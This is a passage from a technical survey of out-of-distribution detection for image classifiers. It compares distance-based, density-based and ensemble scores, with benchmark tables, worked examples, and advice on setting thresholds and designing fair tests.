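*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard set of tests, notes that most of the OOD data in earlier research was far-OOD. Yahiaoui and colleagues ran these tests on networks with ordinary training and reported near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. The table gives the FPR95 in percent.

| Training data and test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
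| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 31.7 | 32.2 | 24.3 |
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 48.2 | 49.9 | 34.0 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 58.7 | 72.3 | 53.7 |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 54.8 | 83.5 | 61.2 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 51.5 | 62.9 | 34.1 |
| ImageNet, near-OOD | 65.7 | 85.5 | 70.9 |

Nearest-neighbour distance did better than softmax confidence on all three far-OOD tests, but on near-OOD images it did so only for CIFAR-10. The other two datasets have many more classes, some of them very similar. An image from an unknown but similar class may therefore lie close to the feature vectors of training images, so its distance would not mark it as unfamiliar. Its softmax confidence can still be low if it lies between two classes.

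Small differences in these tests mean little because most of the OOD collections contain some images of familiar classes, as Müller and Hein point out. Correctly accepting such an image worsens a detector's FPR95.

### Unfamiliar inputs that the network classifies correctly

A large distance means that an input is unlike the training data, but the prediction may still be correct. Rainey and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with heavy random noise added, then tested them on simulated images without the added noise. One network's detector flagged 66% of the test images, but the network classified 98% of the flagged images correctly.

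On real radar images, distance was more informative about errors. The same network was right on 52% of the flagged images and 76% of the accepted ones. However, when Rainey and colleagues compared 50 networks, the networks that had fewer images flagged were significantly more accurate on only one of the four radar test sets. The detectors for all four selected networks flagged every ordinary photograph and every image of pure noise, none of which belonged to any of the classes. The method therefore detected clearly unrelated inputs, but rejecting every flagged image under covariate shift would have discarded many correct answers.

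### Comparing class scores when training data are scarce

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, measure neighbour distances between vectors of class scores (logits) instead of between penultimate-layer features. With ten classes, each vector has only ten numbers, so even a small training set can cover the space fairly well. They use k = 5 for MNIST and k = 10 for CIFAR-10, and do not scale the vectors.

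They also propose a class-conditional score. If d is the k-th neighbour distance over all training examples and d_c is the same distance within class c alone, the score is

$$d+\min_c d_c-\text{average of the other } d_c$$

Suppose a familiar input has d = 2, its closest class is also at distance 2, and the other classes average 12. Its score is 2 + 2 − 12 = −8. If an unfamiliar input has d = 4, a closest class at 4 and other classes averaging 6, its score is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. The plain distances differ by only 2, but the class-conditional scores differ by 10. The score will also be high for a familiar digit halfway between two classes, so it mixes OOD detection with error detection.

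The table gives the average AUROC over four collections of unfamiliar images, using a single ordinary network.

| Training examples | Softmax entropy | Plain distance | Class-conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MNIST digits | 0.468 | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| 1,000 MNIST digits | 0.733 | 0.854 | 0.870 |
| 5,000 MNIST digits | 0.794 | 0.922 | 0.940 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.905 | 0.818 | 0.903 |

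When the network was trained on 500 digits, softmax entropy was slightly worse than chance, while both neighbour scores still worked. On CIFAR-10, where the network was pretrained on ImageNet, plain distance was much worse than entropy, and the class-conditional score only matched it. Neighbours in logit space are therefore most useful when a network is trained on very few examples without pretraining.

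Averaging the logits of 500 networks sampled from a Bayesian neural network improved the class-conditional score further, from 0.870 to 0.938 with 1,000 digits. Better classification may explain part of the improvement, since the Bayesian network classified 95% of digits correctly and the ordinary network 88%.

### Boxes instead of stored examples

Yahiaoui and colleagues store boxes instead of individual training examples. They divide each class's training examples into clusters of similar images and record the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster. These ranges define the cluster's box. For a new input, they count how many features fall outside each box of the predicted class and use the smallest count as the score.

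If a box allows values of 0.1–0.4, 0.0–0.2 and 0.3–0.6 for three features, an input with values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 gets a count of 2, because its first and third values fall outside their ranges. Another version adds up how far the values fall outside, which here gives 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Adding new training data to a cluster only requires widening the box where necessary. But a single extreme training example also widens the box, and the detector may then accept unfamiliar inputs.

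The number of boxes for each class is the square root of the number of training examples in that class, or about 35 for ImageNet. Storing the boxes takes about 70,000 numbers per feature, compared with 1.28 million for storing every example. A 1% random sample takes only 12,800, so saving space is not in itself a reason to choose boxes.

The boxes detected unfamiliar images better than the nearest-neighbour method did in several tests. The best results came from averaging the counts for every class, weighted by the classifier's predicted probabilities. On ImageNet, this gave an FPR95 of 22.4% for far-OOD images and 66.2% for near-OOD ones, compared with 34.1% and 70.9% for the nearest-neighbour method. Without the weighting, the figures were 34.8% and 71.9%, slightly worse than the nearest-neighbour method's, so the improvement on ImageNet came from adding the classifier's own uncertainty.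 SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal activations and doesn't measure distance, did better still, at 16.5% and 59.8%.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the improvement on far-OOD images came mainly from using extra layers. With only penultimate features, the boxes had a far-OOD AUROC of 0.925 on CIFAR-10 and 0.835 on CIFAR-100, close to the 0.930 and 0.824 of nearest neighbours. Results with a Vision Transformer are better evidence that the boxes themselves help. Using only the output of its last block and no weighting, the boxes reached a near-OOD AUROC of 0.820 on ImageNet, compared with 0.741 for nearest neighbours and 0.790 for Mahalanobis distance.

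## Training features whose distances are informative

Distance scores work only if the network gives unfamiliar inputs different feature vectors from familiar ones. Suppose a network sorts photographs of cars into red and blue. It needs only colour, so it could reduce each photograph to a single number for redness. A red car might get 0.9, and so might a red apple. The distance between them would be zero, so no distance score could distinguish them, however many training examples the detector stored. If the network also measured roundness, say 0.2 for the car and 0.9 for the apple, they would be 0.7 apart.

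Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues described this problem, called feature collapse, in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). They use an example task to explain why ordinary training encourages it. Each input has two numbers, both usually between −3 and 3, and the label is the sign of the first, apart from occasional errors. The best classifier therefore ignores the second number and gives (1, 1000) the same answer as (1, 0), although the training data contained nothing like (1, 1000). A penalty on large weights, which most training includes, makes this more likely, because a weight on the second number would add to the penalty without improving the predictions.

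Whether a detector should flag (1, 1000) depends on what the second number means. A value of 1,000 is alarming if it is a blood measurement, but the classifier is right to ignore it if it is the temperature on a distant planet. We can't tell from the labels which case applies, so any remedy for feature collapse needs an assumption or information from another source.

### Contrastive training

Supervised contrastive training compares the examples in a batch with one another. It pulls examples of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. If z is an example's scaled vector and z⁺ is the vector of another example from its class, the loss is

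$$-\ln\frac{e^{z\cdot z^+/\tau}}{\sum_{a}e^{z\cdot a/\tau}}$$

averaged over all examples of that class in the batch. The sum runs over every other example, and τ controls how heavily the closest ones count. Suppose the batch contains one other example of the same class, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and one example of a different class. With τ = 0.1, the loss is 0.31 if the different class has a similarity of 0.8, and 0.0003 if it has one of 0.1.

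Sun and colleagues found that this training improved nearest-neighbour detection. The average FPR95 fell from 29.2% to 11.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.7% to 38.5% on ImageNet. Detection improved for all five collections of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10 and for three of the four on ImageNet. The exception was Textures, where the FPR95 rose from 10.9% to 15.6%. The FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance also fell, to 16.5% on CIFAR-10 and 63.2% on ImageNet, so the benefit is not specific to nearest neighbours.

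However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, so some of the improvement may come from longer training or a better classifier. On CIFAR-10, the contrastive network was trained for 500 epochs and the ordinary one for 100. The contrastive networks were also more accurate, reaching 79.1% on ImageNet compared with 75.1% for the ordinary network.

The contrastive loss does not rule out feature collapse either. In the car example, a network that computed only redness would place all red cars together and all blue cars far away, which would give a low loss. The method may limit the damage because the loss applies to 128 numbers from a small extra network, called the projection head, while the detector uses the longer feature vector that goes into it. Using the longer vector gave better detection on all the ImageNet test collections, and Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because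 it retains more information.

### Limits on stretching and shrinking

A more direct remedy is to limit how much the network can change distances. For any two inputs x and x′ with feature vectors f(x) and f(x′), the requirement is

$$K_L\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; K_U\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower limit K_L prevents feature collapse. If a car and an apple are 10 apart as images and K_L is 0.1, their feature vectors must be at least 1 apart. The upper limit K_U stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

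The lower limit can conflict with accuracy. A photograph and a copy shifted slightly to one side are far apart in pixels, but a good classifier should treat them alike. A strict lower limit would force it to keep their features apart. The methods below therefore encourage both limits without fully enforcing them.

DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification), the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax with a comparison between the input and one central point per class. The score for class c is

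$$K_c=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert W_c f(x)-e_c\rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where e_c is a running average of the class's training vectors, n is their length, W_c is a matrix learned for that class and σ sets the scale. With σ = 0.1, an average squared difference of 0.01 per feature gives a score of 0.61, and one of 0.04 gives 0.14. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score, and if even that score is low, the input is far from every class.

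To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Bigl\lVert\nabla_x\sum_c K_c\Bigr\rVert^2-1\right)^2$$

The gradient measures how strongly the scores respond to changes in the input, and the penalty grows when the response is either too weak or too strong. Penalising only strong responses would not be enough, because a network that gave every input the same features would avoid the penalty. On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, DUQ with the two-sided penalty gave high uncertainty everywhere away from the data. With a one-sided penalty, or none, it gave confident predictions in some regions far from any training point. A deep ensemble did badly on the same data because all its members learned nearly the same boundary between the crescents.

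On CIFAR-10, with house numbers as OOD data, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered its accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary network scored 0.906 and an ensemble of five scored 0.933. The penalty mattered much less when DUQ was trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing and tested on MNIST digits. Its AUROC was 0.948 without the penalty and 0.955 with the best value of λ, while larger values reduced it to about 0.93. The ensemble reached only 0.861, so most of DUQ's advantage over it came from scoring distance to the classes.

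Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why the penalty works. It controls the response in only one direction at each input, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the features could still collapse in all the other directions.

DUQ takes little computation to run, but training it takes about as long as training five ordinary networks. One epoch took 103 seconds, compared with 105 for the five networks and 21 for one. DUQ is also hard to apply to larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach a reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a ResNet-50, and attributes this to the gradient penalty. Replacing the penalty with spectral normalisation made training possible after careful tuning.

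Spectral normalisation shrinks a layer's weights whenever the layer could stretch a distance by more than a chosen factor. On its own, it sets only an upper limit. SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, gets a lower limit as well by using residual connections. A block with a residual connection adds its output g(x) to its input x instead of replacing it. If g stretches distances by at most a factor c, then

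$$(1-c)\lVert x-x'\rVert \le \lVert x+g(x)-x'-g(x')\rVert \le (1+c)\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

With c = 0.5, two inputs that start 1 apart are between 0.5 and 1.5 apart after one block. After ten blocks, they are only guaranteed to be between 0.001 and 58 apart. If c is 1 or more, there is no lower limit above zero. The constraint therefore encourages informative distances without guaranteeing them. SNGP's last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data.

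### Separating unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP are needed. Their own method, DDU, keeps the ordinary softmax classifier, with residual connections and spectral normalisation. After training, it fits a normal distribution to the feature vectors of each class, with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. The density of a new feature vector z is

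$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

where π_c is the share of training examples in class c. This resembles the Mahalanobis detector, but each class has its own covariance.

DDU uses density to measure epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. If the density is low, the input is unfamiliar and the prediction should not be trusted, whatever its entropy. If the density is high, the entropy shows whether the input is clear or ambiguous. DUQ can't reliably tell ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, because a digit halfway between a 3 and an 8 may be far from both class centres, just like an unfamiliar input.

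Mukhoti and colleagues tested the idea on Dirty-MNIST, which adds artificially ambiguous digits to MNIST, and used Fashion-MNIST's images of clothing as OOD data. Softmax entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing ranged from low to high. Density separated clothing from digits but did not distinguish clear digits from ambiguous ones. It separated clothing from digits only with a spectrally normalised ResNet-18. With LeNet and VGG-16, older designs without residual connections, the densities of clothing and digits overlapped.

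A single network's entropy is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar. Suppose an ensemble's averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.6 nats on both an unfamiliar input and an ambiguous one, but the members' disagreement is 0.4 nats on the unfamiliar input and 0.1 on the ambiguous one. Subtracting the disagreement gives the members' average entropy, which is 0.2 nats on the unfamiliar input and 0.5 on the ambiguous one. At least one member is therefore more certain about the unfamiliar input than about the ambiguous one, and someone who trained only one network could have ended up with that member.

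The table gives the AUROC of a large ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, averaged over 25 runs. The ensembles have five members. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10: house numbers | CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10: Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-100: house numbers | CIFAR-100: Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
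| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| DDU density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Ensemble entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.770 | 0.828 |

DDU detected unfamiliar images about as well as the ensemble on four of the five tests, and much better when a CIFAR-100 network was shown images of house numbers. The ensemble still classified more accurately, with 96.6% against 96.0% on CIFAR-10 and 82.8% against 81.0% on CIFAR-100. DDU can therefore replace an ensemble as a detector, but it doesn't improve the predictions as averaging an ensemble's outputs does.

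Density was also useful for choosing which examples to label. Starting from 20 labelled MNIST digits, DDU needed 160 to reach 90% accuracy, compared with 245 for softmax entropy and 155 for the disagreement of a three-member ensemble. When ambiguous digits outnumbered ordinary ones by 60 to 1, DDU reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while softmax entropy never got much above 50% because it kept selecting ambiguous digits.

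It is less clear how much of this success depends on spectral normalisation. Without it, the density's AUROC for the CIFAR-10 network fell from 0.979 to 0.961 on house numbers, and by less than 0.01 on the other two collections. The density still did better than softmax entropy on all three. For the CIFAR-100 network, removing spectral normalisation made no difference on house numbers but reduced the AUROC on Tiny-ImageNet from 0.831 to 0.781. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that residual connections may already provide much of the same benefit.

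The design of the network matters on ImageNet too. On ImageNet-O, whose images are chosen because a classifier is confident about them, DDU had an AUROC of 0.594 with a ResNet-50, compared with 0.555 for disagreement among three networks. With VGG-16, DDU did worse than disagreement, scoring 0.517 compared with 0.566. None of these scores is high enough for a useful detector. Gillis and Trappenberg cite 2022 work by Postels and colleagues, which found that single-network methods of this kind are sensitive to design and training choices.

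### Pretrained encoders and narrow training data

A network trained on a large, varied collection of images has had to represent many kinds of difference between them, so its features can supply information that a small set of labels doesn't. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Class Subspace* with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels.

Yang and colleagues used eight datasets, each from a single domain such as satellite images, tissue samples or photographs of food, and withheld about a third of the classes in each. The unfamiliar inputs were images from the withheld classes and images from other domains, such as house numbers, ordinary photographs and chest X-rays. They report the percentage of familiar inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. This swaps the roles of familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the usual FPR95, but lower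 is still better.

| Features and score | Other domains | Withheld classes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen DINOv2, Mahalanobis | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, Mahalanobis | 22.3% | 68.3% |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2, neighbours | 31.9% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-50, Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| ResNet-50, neighbours | 35.0% | 70.3% |

With DINOv2's original weights, detection was almost perfect for other domains but very poor for withheld classes. Its features easily distinguish a tissue sample from a house number, but it was not trained to separate one class of tissue from another. Fine-tuning, which continues training on the narrow dataset, improved the detection of withheld classes but made false alarms on other domains about twenty times as common. A pretrained encoder is therefore most useful for far-OOD detection if its weights stay fixed.

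The near-perfect result may be partly due to an easy test. Most of the other-domain images were digits or everyday photographs, which look nothing like tissue or satellite images. Yang and colleagues added the chest X-rays to include something outside DINOv2's training data, but they report only averages over the whole mixture.

### Why neighbour distance fails on a narrow domain

Yang and colleagues explain the ResNet-50's results as a form of feature collapse. The training images of tissue all share a microscope, staining and texture. These properties don't help tell the classes apart, so the network can learn to classify the images without representing them, even though they distinguish tissue from a photograph of a street.

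To measure the effect, they calculated the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of directions in which the feature vectors vary. Variance spread evenly over five directions gives an effective rank of 5. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but on colon tissue with six training classes the effective rank was only 5.2. The effective rank was close to the number of classes on six of the eight datasets. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of rubbish, which vary much more within each class.

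Their theorem concerns what happens when features lie almost entirely in the directions that separate the classes. Let τ² be an upper limit on the average squared length of the part of a feature vector outside those directions, for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. Let ε measure how much the two groups differ within them. The theorem bounds the gap between the two groups' neighbour distances:

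$$W_1 \le \varepsilon + 4\tau^2$$

Here W₁ is the average amount the distances in one group would have to shift to match those in the other. Both terms are small if unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones within the class directions and training has suppressed everything else.

For example, suppose familiar inputs typically lie 0.3 from their k-th neighbour. An unfamiliar input that matches them in the class directions but differs by 0.1 in a suppressed direction lies at a distance of

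$$\sqrt{0.3^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.316$$

If the distances of familiar inputs normally range from 0.2 to 0.4, nobody could notice a difference of 0.016.

The theorem's exact bound is too strong. Suppose the training examples are so dense in the class directions that a familiar input's neighbour distance is almost zero, and that every unfamiliar input lies 0.1 outside those directions. The two groups' distances then differ by 0.1, but with ε = 0 the theorem's bound is only 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. An earlier step of the proof gives a term proportional to τ instead of τ². With that term, the bound would hold in this case and the general argument would still work.

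The same case shows that detection can still work when the gap in distance is small, since a threshold of 0.05 would separate the two groups perfectly. The theorem therefore identifies a condition under which neighbour distance is likely to fail, but doesn't prove that it must. In nearly all the experiments, unfamiliar inputs extended further outside the class directions than familiar ones, so the features still held some information for telling them apart. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to directions with little variance, which may be why it did better than neighbour distance on other domains.

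The proposed remedy, teacher-guided training, takes each training image's DINOv2 feature vector and removes the directions that separate the class averages. For example, if the vector, measured from the overall average, is (3, 4) and the first direction separates the classes, (0, 4) remains. The network being trained must predict the direction of this remainder from its own features, in addition to the class. It therefore has to represent properties such as texture and lighting that it could discard if it were trained only on the labels. After training, the network runs without DINOv2 or the extra prediction, so it takes no longer to run than before.

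On the ResNet-50, this reduced false alarms on other domains from 25.6% to 13.9% with Mahalanobis distance. With neighbour distance, they fell from 35.0% to 22.7% according to the results table, or to 20.1% according to the text. On withheld classes, the rate fell from 70.1% to 59.1% with Mahalanobis distance, but only from 70.3% to 68.4% with neighbour distance. Average classification accuracy rose slightly; the main exception was yoga poses, where it fell by 4.1 points.

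The remedy closed less than half of the gap to frozen DINOv2 on other domains. If there is time to run a second network, it may be better to use frozen DINOv2 to reject images from other domains and the classifier's own features to detect new classes. Neither approach solves the harder problem of detecting new classes, since even the best result on withheld classes flagged 59% of familiar images.

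### When tighter classes help and when they harm

Contrastive training makes classes more compact, and in the tests by Sun and colleagues it improved detection. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, reports the opposite for a different way of tightening classes. Centre loss adds a penalty proportional to

$$\lVert z-c_y\rVert^2$$

where z is an example's feature vector and c_y is the centre of its class. On CIFAR-10, a detector had an average AUROC of 0.937 with centre loss and 0.948 without it. The difference was largest on house numbers, at 0.916 against 0.937. Accuracy was slightly higher with centre loss, at 93.4% compared with 93.1%.

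This is weak evidence because the comparison used a single random seed. Five runs with centre loss had a standard deviation of 0.0085, not much less than the difference of 0.0117. The one run without centre loss did better than all five, but Ray did not repeat it with other seeds. The detector also combines Mahalanobis distance, similarity to the class averages and softmax entropy in a small network trained on noise and some house numbers, so the result may not apply to plain neighbour distance.

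Ray hypothesises that centre loss narrows the gaps between classes or makes the covariance matrix unreliable. The one measurement of compactness doesn't clearly support narrower gaps, because the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them rose from 2.5 to 7.5.

The results are compatible if detection depends on how much training shrinks the distances for unfamiliar inputs compared with familiar ones. Suppose familiar inputs lie 0.5 from their nearest neighbours and unfamiliar inputs lie 1.0 from the nearest familiar ones. If training reduces these distances to 0.1 and 0.8, the classes become more compact and the unfamiliar inputs stand out more. If it reduces them to 0.1 and 0.15, the classes are just as compact, because compactness depends only on familiar inputs, but the unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect.

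Several differences could explain why contrastive training does better in this comparison. Its loss pulls each class together and pushes different classes apart, whereas centre loss only pulls each class together. It also acts on the output of the projection head, so the features that the detector uses can keep information that the loss would otherwise remove. Sun and colleagues also trained for longer, which may have helped.

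The effect of contrastive training also depends on the training data. In the single-domain tests by Yang and colleagues, it raised the false alarm rate of neighbour distance on other domains from 35.0% to 44.4%, but lowered it on withheld classes from 70.3% to 64.7%. This fits their account, because pulling a narrow set of images together does not require a network to keep the properties that all of them share. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain many kinds of scene, so telling their classes apart requires more varied features.

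No experiment has compared contrastive training and centre loss on the same network, with equal training time, several seeds and the same distance score. Until one does, the compactness of the classes is a poor guide to choosing a training method. A better guide is how well the method detects held-out kinds of unfamiliar input.

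## Setting the threshold, testing the detector and choosing a method

To use any of these scores, someone has to choose a threshold and decide what the system does with inputs that score above it. The right choice depends on how often unfamiliar inputs arrive and how serious a mistake would be, and neither AUROC nor FPR95 takes these into account.

### Setting the threshold

The procedure is the same for ensemble scores and neighbour distances:

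1. Collect familiar inputs that none of the networks trained on, from the same source as the inputs expected in use.
2. Score them with exactly the procedure that will run in use.
3. Decide what share of familiar inputs may raise a false alarm.
4. Set the threshold at the matching percentile. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 2,000 held-out inputs, this is about the 100th-highest score.
5. Decide what happens to flagged inputs.
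6. Check the threshold regularly, and set it again whenever the network changes.

As with DkNN, using training examples to set the threshold would make it far too low, because each example is its own nearest neighbour. Ensembles have a similar problem, since their members agree more on examples they were trained on.

A strict threshold needs more held-out data. For a false-alarm rate f and n held-out inputs, the rate in use varies from one held-out set to another with a standard deviation of about

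$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}$$

With a target of 5% and 1,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points. It is also 0.7 points with a target of 1% and only 200 inputs, so in that case the true rate could easily be double the target.

The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on what happens to flagged inputs. A clinic that receives 10,000 scans a month and has time to review 300 cannot use a 5% rate, which would flag about 500 familiar scans. A factory that sets doubtful parts aside for later inspection may be able to accept more false alarms.

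Conditions also change after the threshold is set. *OpenOOD v1.5* tests this by adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the same classes to the familiar ImageNet test images. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 10 percentage points. For softmax confidence, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and the far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.723. The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%, and it misclassified many of the familiar images that looked suspicious, so not all the additional false alarms were harmful.

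A simple way to notice such changes is to track the share of inputs that the detector flags. If it normally flags 5% of 2,000 inputs a week, chance alone will rarely move this by more than one percentage point. A rise to 9% means that something has changed, but a person has to look at a sample of the flagged inputs to find out what. If they belong to new classes, the detector is working as intended. If they show familiar classes under new lighting and the predictions are mostly right, the threshold needs to be set again on new held-out examples. Using all recent inputs unchecked would make the detector accept the new classes too. A person also needs to check a sample of accepted inputs to find any that the detector should have flagged.

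### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector has an FPR95 of 11%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, it flags 89 of the OOD inputs. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones (5%). Only 89 of the 584 flagged inputs, or about 15%, are OOD.

If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, d the share of those that the detector flags and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

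$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

The same detector gives very different results as π changes:

| OOD inputs among 10,000 | OOD inputs flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 89 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 890 | 450 | 66% |

When OOD inputs are rare, catching more of them hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the detector caught all 100 OOD inputs in the middle row, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If a stricter threshold flagged 1% of familiar inputs and still caught 60 OOD inputs, 38% of the alarms would be correct, but the detector would miss 40 OOD inputs instead of 11.

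A low percentage can still be acceptable. The original threshold produces 5.6 false alarms for each OOD input it catches, so it is worth using if missing an OOD input is more than 5.6 times as bad as checking a familiar one. But this calculation leaves out the possibility that people who see mostly false alarms may stop checking alarms carefully.

Standard tests contain a much higher proportion of OOD inputs than most systems will receive in use. For ImageNet, *OpenOOD v1.5* uses 45,000 familiar test images, and one of its OOD collections, SSB-hard, contains 49,000. With that mixture, a detector with an FPR95 of 11% would be right in 95% of its alarms. AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on the mixture, but the area under the precision–recall curve does, and *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that too. Users therefore need to calculate the share of correct alarms for the OOD rate they expect in use.

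### Selective prediction

A system that can decline to answer trades the number of inputs it answers against its error rate on them. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A risk–coverage curve shows the risk at each level of coverage. One can plot it by sorting labelled test inputs from most to least trusted, then calculating the error rate among the first 10%, the first 20% and so on.

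Suppose a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 test inputs wrong:

| Coverage | Inputs answered | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 90% | 900 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 70% | 700 | 21 | 3% |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 1% |

If a 3% risk is acceptable, the system can answer 70% of inputs. A useless score would leave the risk at 10% at every coverage, while a perfect one would reject exactly the 100 wrong answers and reach zero risk at 90% coverage. The area under the risk-coverage curve summarises performance in one number, but it also depends on the classifier's accuracy, so a more accurate classifier can have a smaller area even if its score is worse at ranking its answers.

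The curve can also include inputs from new classes if every answer to them is counted as wrong. It can then be used to compare a score that mainly detects misclassified inputs with one that mainly detects OOD inputs. Suppose the network misclassifies 10% of familiar inputs. At 80% coverage, suppose confidence detects two thirds of these errors and half of the OOD inputs, while distance detects two ninths of the errors and nine tenths of the OOD inputs.

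If 100 of 1,000 inputs are OOD, there are 190 possible errors. Either score leaves 80 of them among the 800 answers, for a risk of 10%. If only 10 inputs are OOD, there are 109 possible errors. Confidence leaves 38 of them, for a risk of 4.8%, and distance leaves 78, for a risk of 9.8%. A detector that is excellent at finding new classes can therefore be the wrong choice when inputs from new classes are rare.

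Under covariate shift such as blur, rejecting a photograph that the classifier would have labelled correctly reduces coverage without removing an error. A detector that flags every change will therefore have a worse curve on a test set with realistic blur.

### Designing a fair test

Testing a detector on a single OOD collection reveals little about it, since both softmax confidence and neighbour distance can do well on one collection and badly on another. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses two near-OOD collections and three or four far-OOD ones for each set of familiar classes. It also sets aside OOD images for choosing settings such as k, drawn from classes that do not appear in the OOD test collections. Some earlier studies chose their settings on the test images, which makes the results too optimistic.

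Test images can be too similar to those used for tuning, even when no image appears in both sets. Ray trained part of a detector on 5,000 images of house numbers and tested it on 21,032 others from the same collection. This measures only how well the detector recognises house numbers, so it doesn't show how well the detector would recognise something its designer had not thought of.

Using separate classes for training and testing is not always enough either. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to be uncertain on a collection of unfamiliar images. In the CIFAR-100 test, those images came from 597 ImageNet classes, none of which appear in the OOD test collections. The average near-OOD AUROC was 0.883, compared with 0.803 for ordinary softmax confidence. But *RankOOD* (2025) lists the two near-OOD collections separately, and the improvement came entirely from Tiny-ImageNet, which also comes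 from ImageNet and resembles the unfamiliar images used in training. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.999 on Tiny-ImageNet but lowered it from 0.785 to 0.767 on CIFAR-10.

Results can also vary greatly between networks that differ only in their random seeds. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained the same DenseNet-121 design on ImageNet five times. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 74.3% to 74.5%. But with RankFeat, a detector that removes the strongest component of the features before scoring an input, the FPR95 on iNaturalist's plant photographs ranged from 46.6% to 84.7%. The energy score was much better than RankFeat on one network (53.3% against 84.7%) and worse on another (60.9% against 46.6%), so a test on a single network could have favoured either detector.

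Softmax confidence varied less, from 55.7% to 61.0%. A comparison should therefore report the average and the spread over several training runs. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses three runs for its smaller datasets, but only one pretrained network for the full ImageNet.

AUROC and FPR95 are both worth reporting. *OODD* (2025) describes AUROC as the more comprehensive measure because FPR95 considers only one threshold. But a detector in use also has only one threshold, and if that threshold allows 1% false alarms, neither measure describes its performance well. It is better to also report the share of OOD inputs the detector catches at its planned threshold.

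### Familiar objects in unfamiliar test sets

ImageNet has a thousand classes, so it is hard to find photographs that show none of them. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each commonly used OOD dataset and counted those that showed an ImageNet class.

| OOD collection | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
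| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the class names. Places includes hayfields, for example, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other images happen to contain an object from an ImageNet class, such as oranges behind a flying fox. Images in the Textures class "striped" often show zebras.

Correctly accepting such images worsens a detector's FPR95. A detector that rejected every truly unfamiliar image and accepted 95% of familiar ones would still have a measured FPR95 of about 57% on Places, because it would accept 95% of the 59.5% of images that are familiar.

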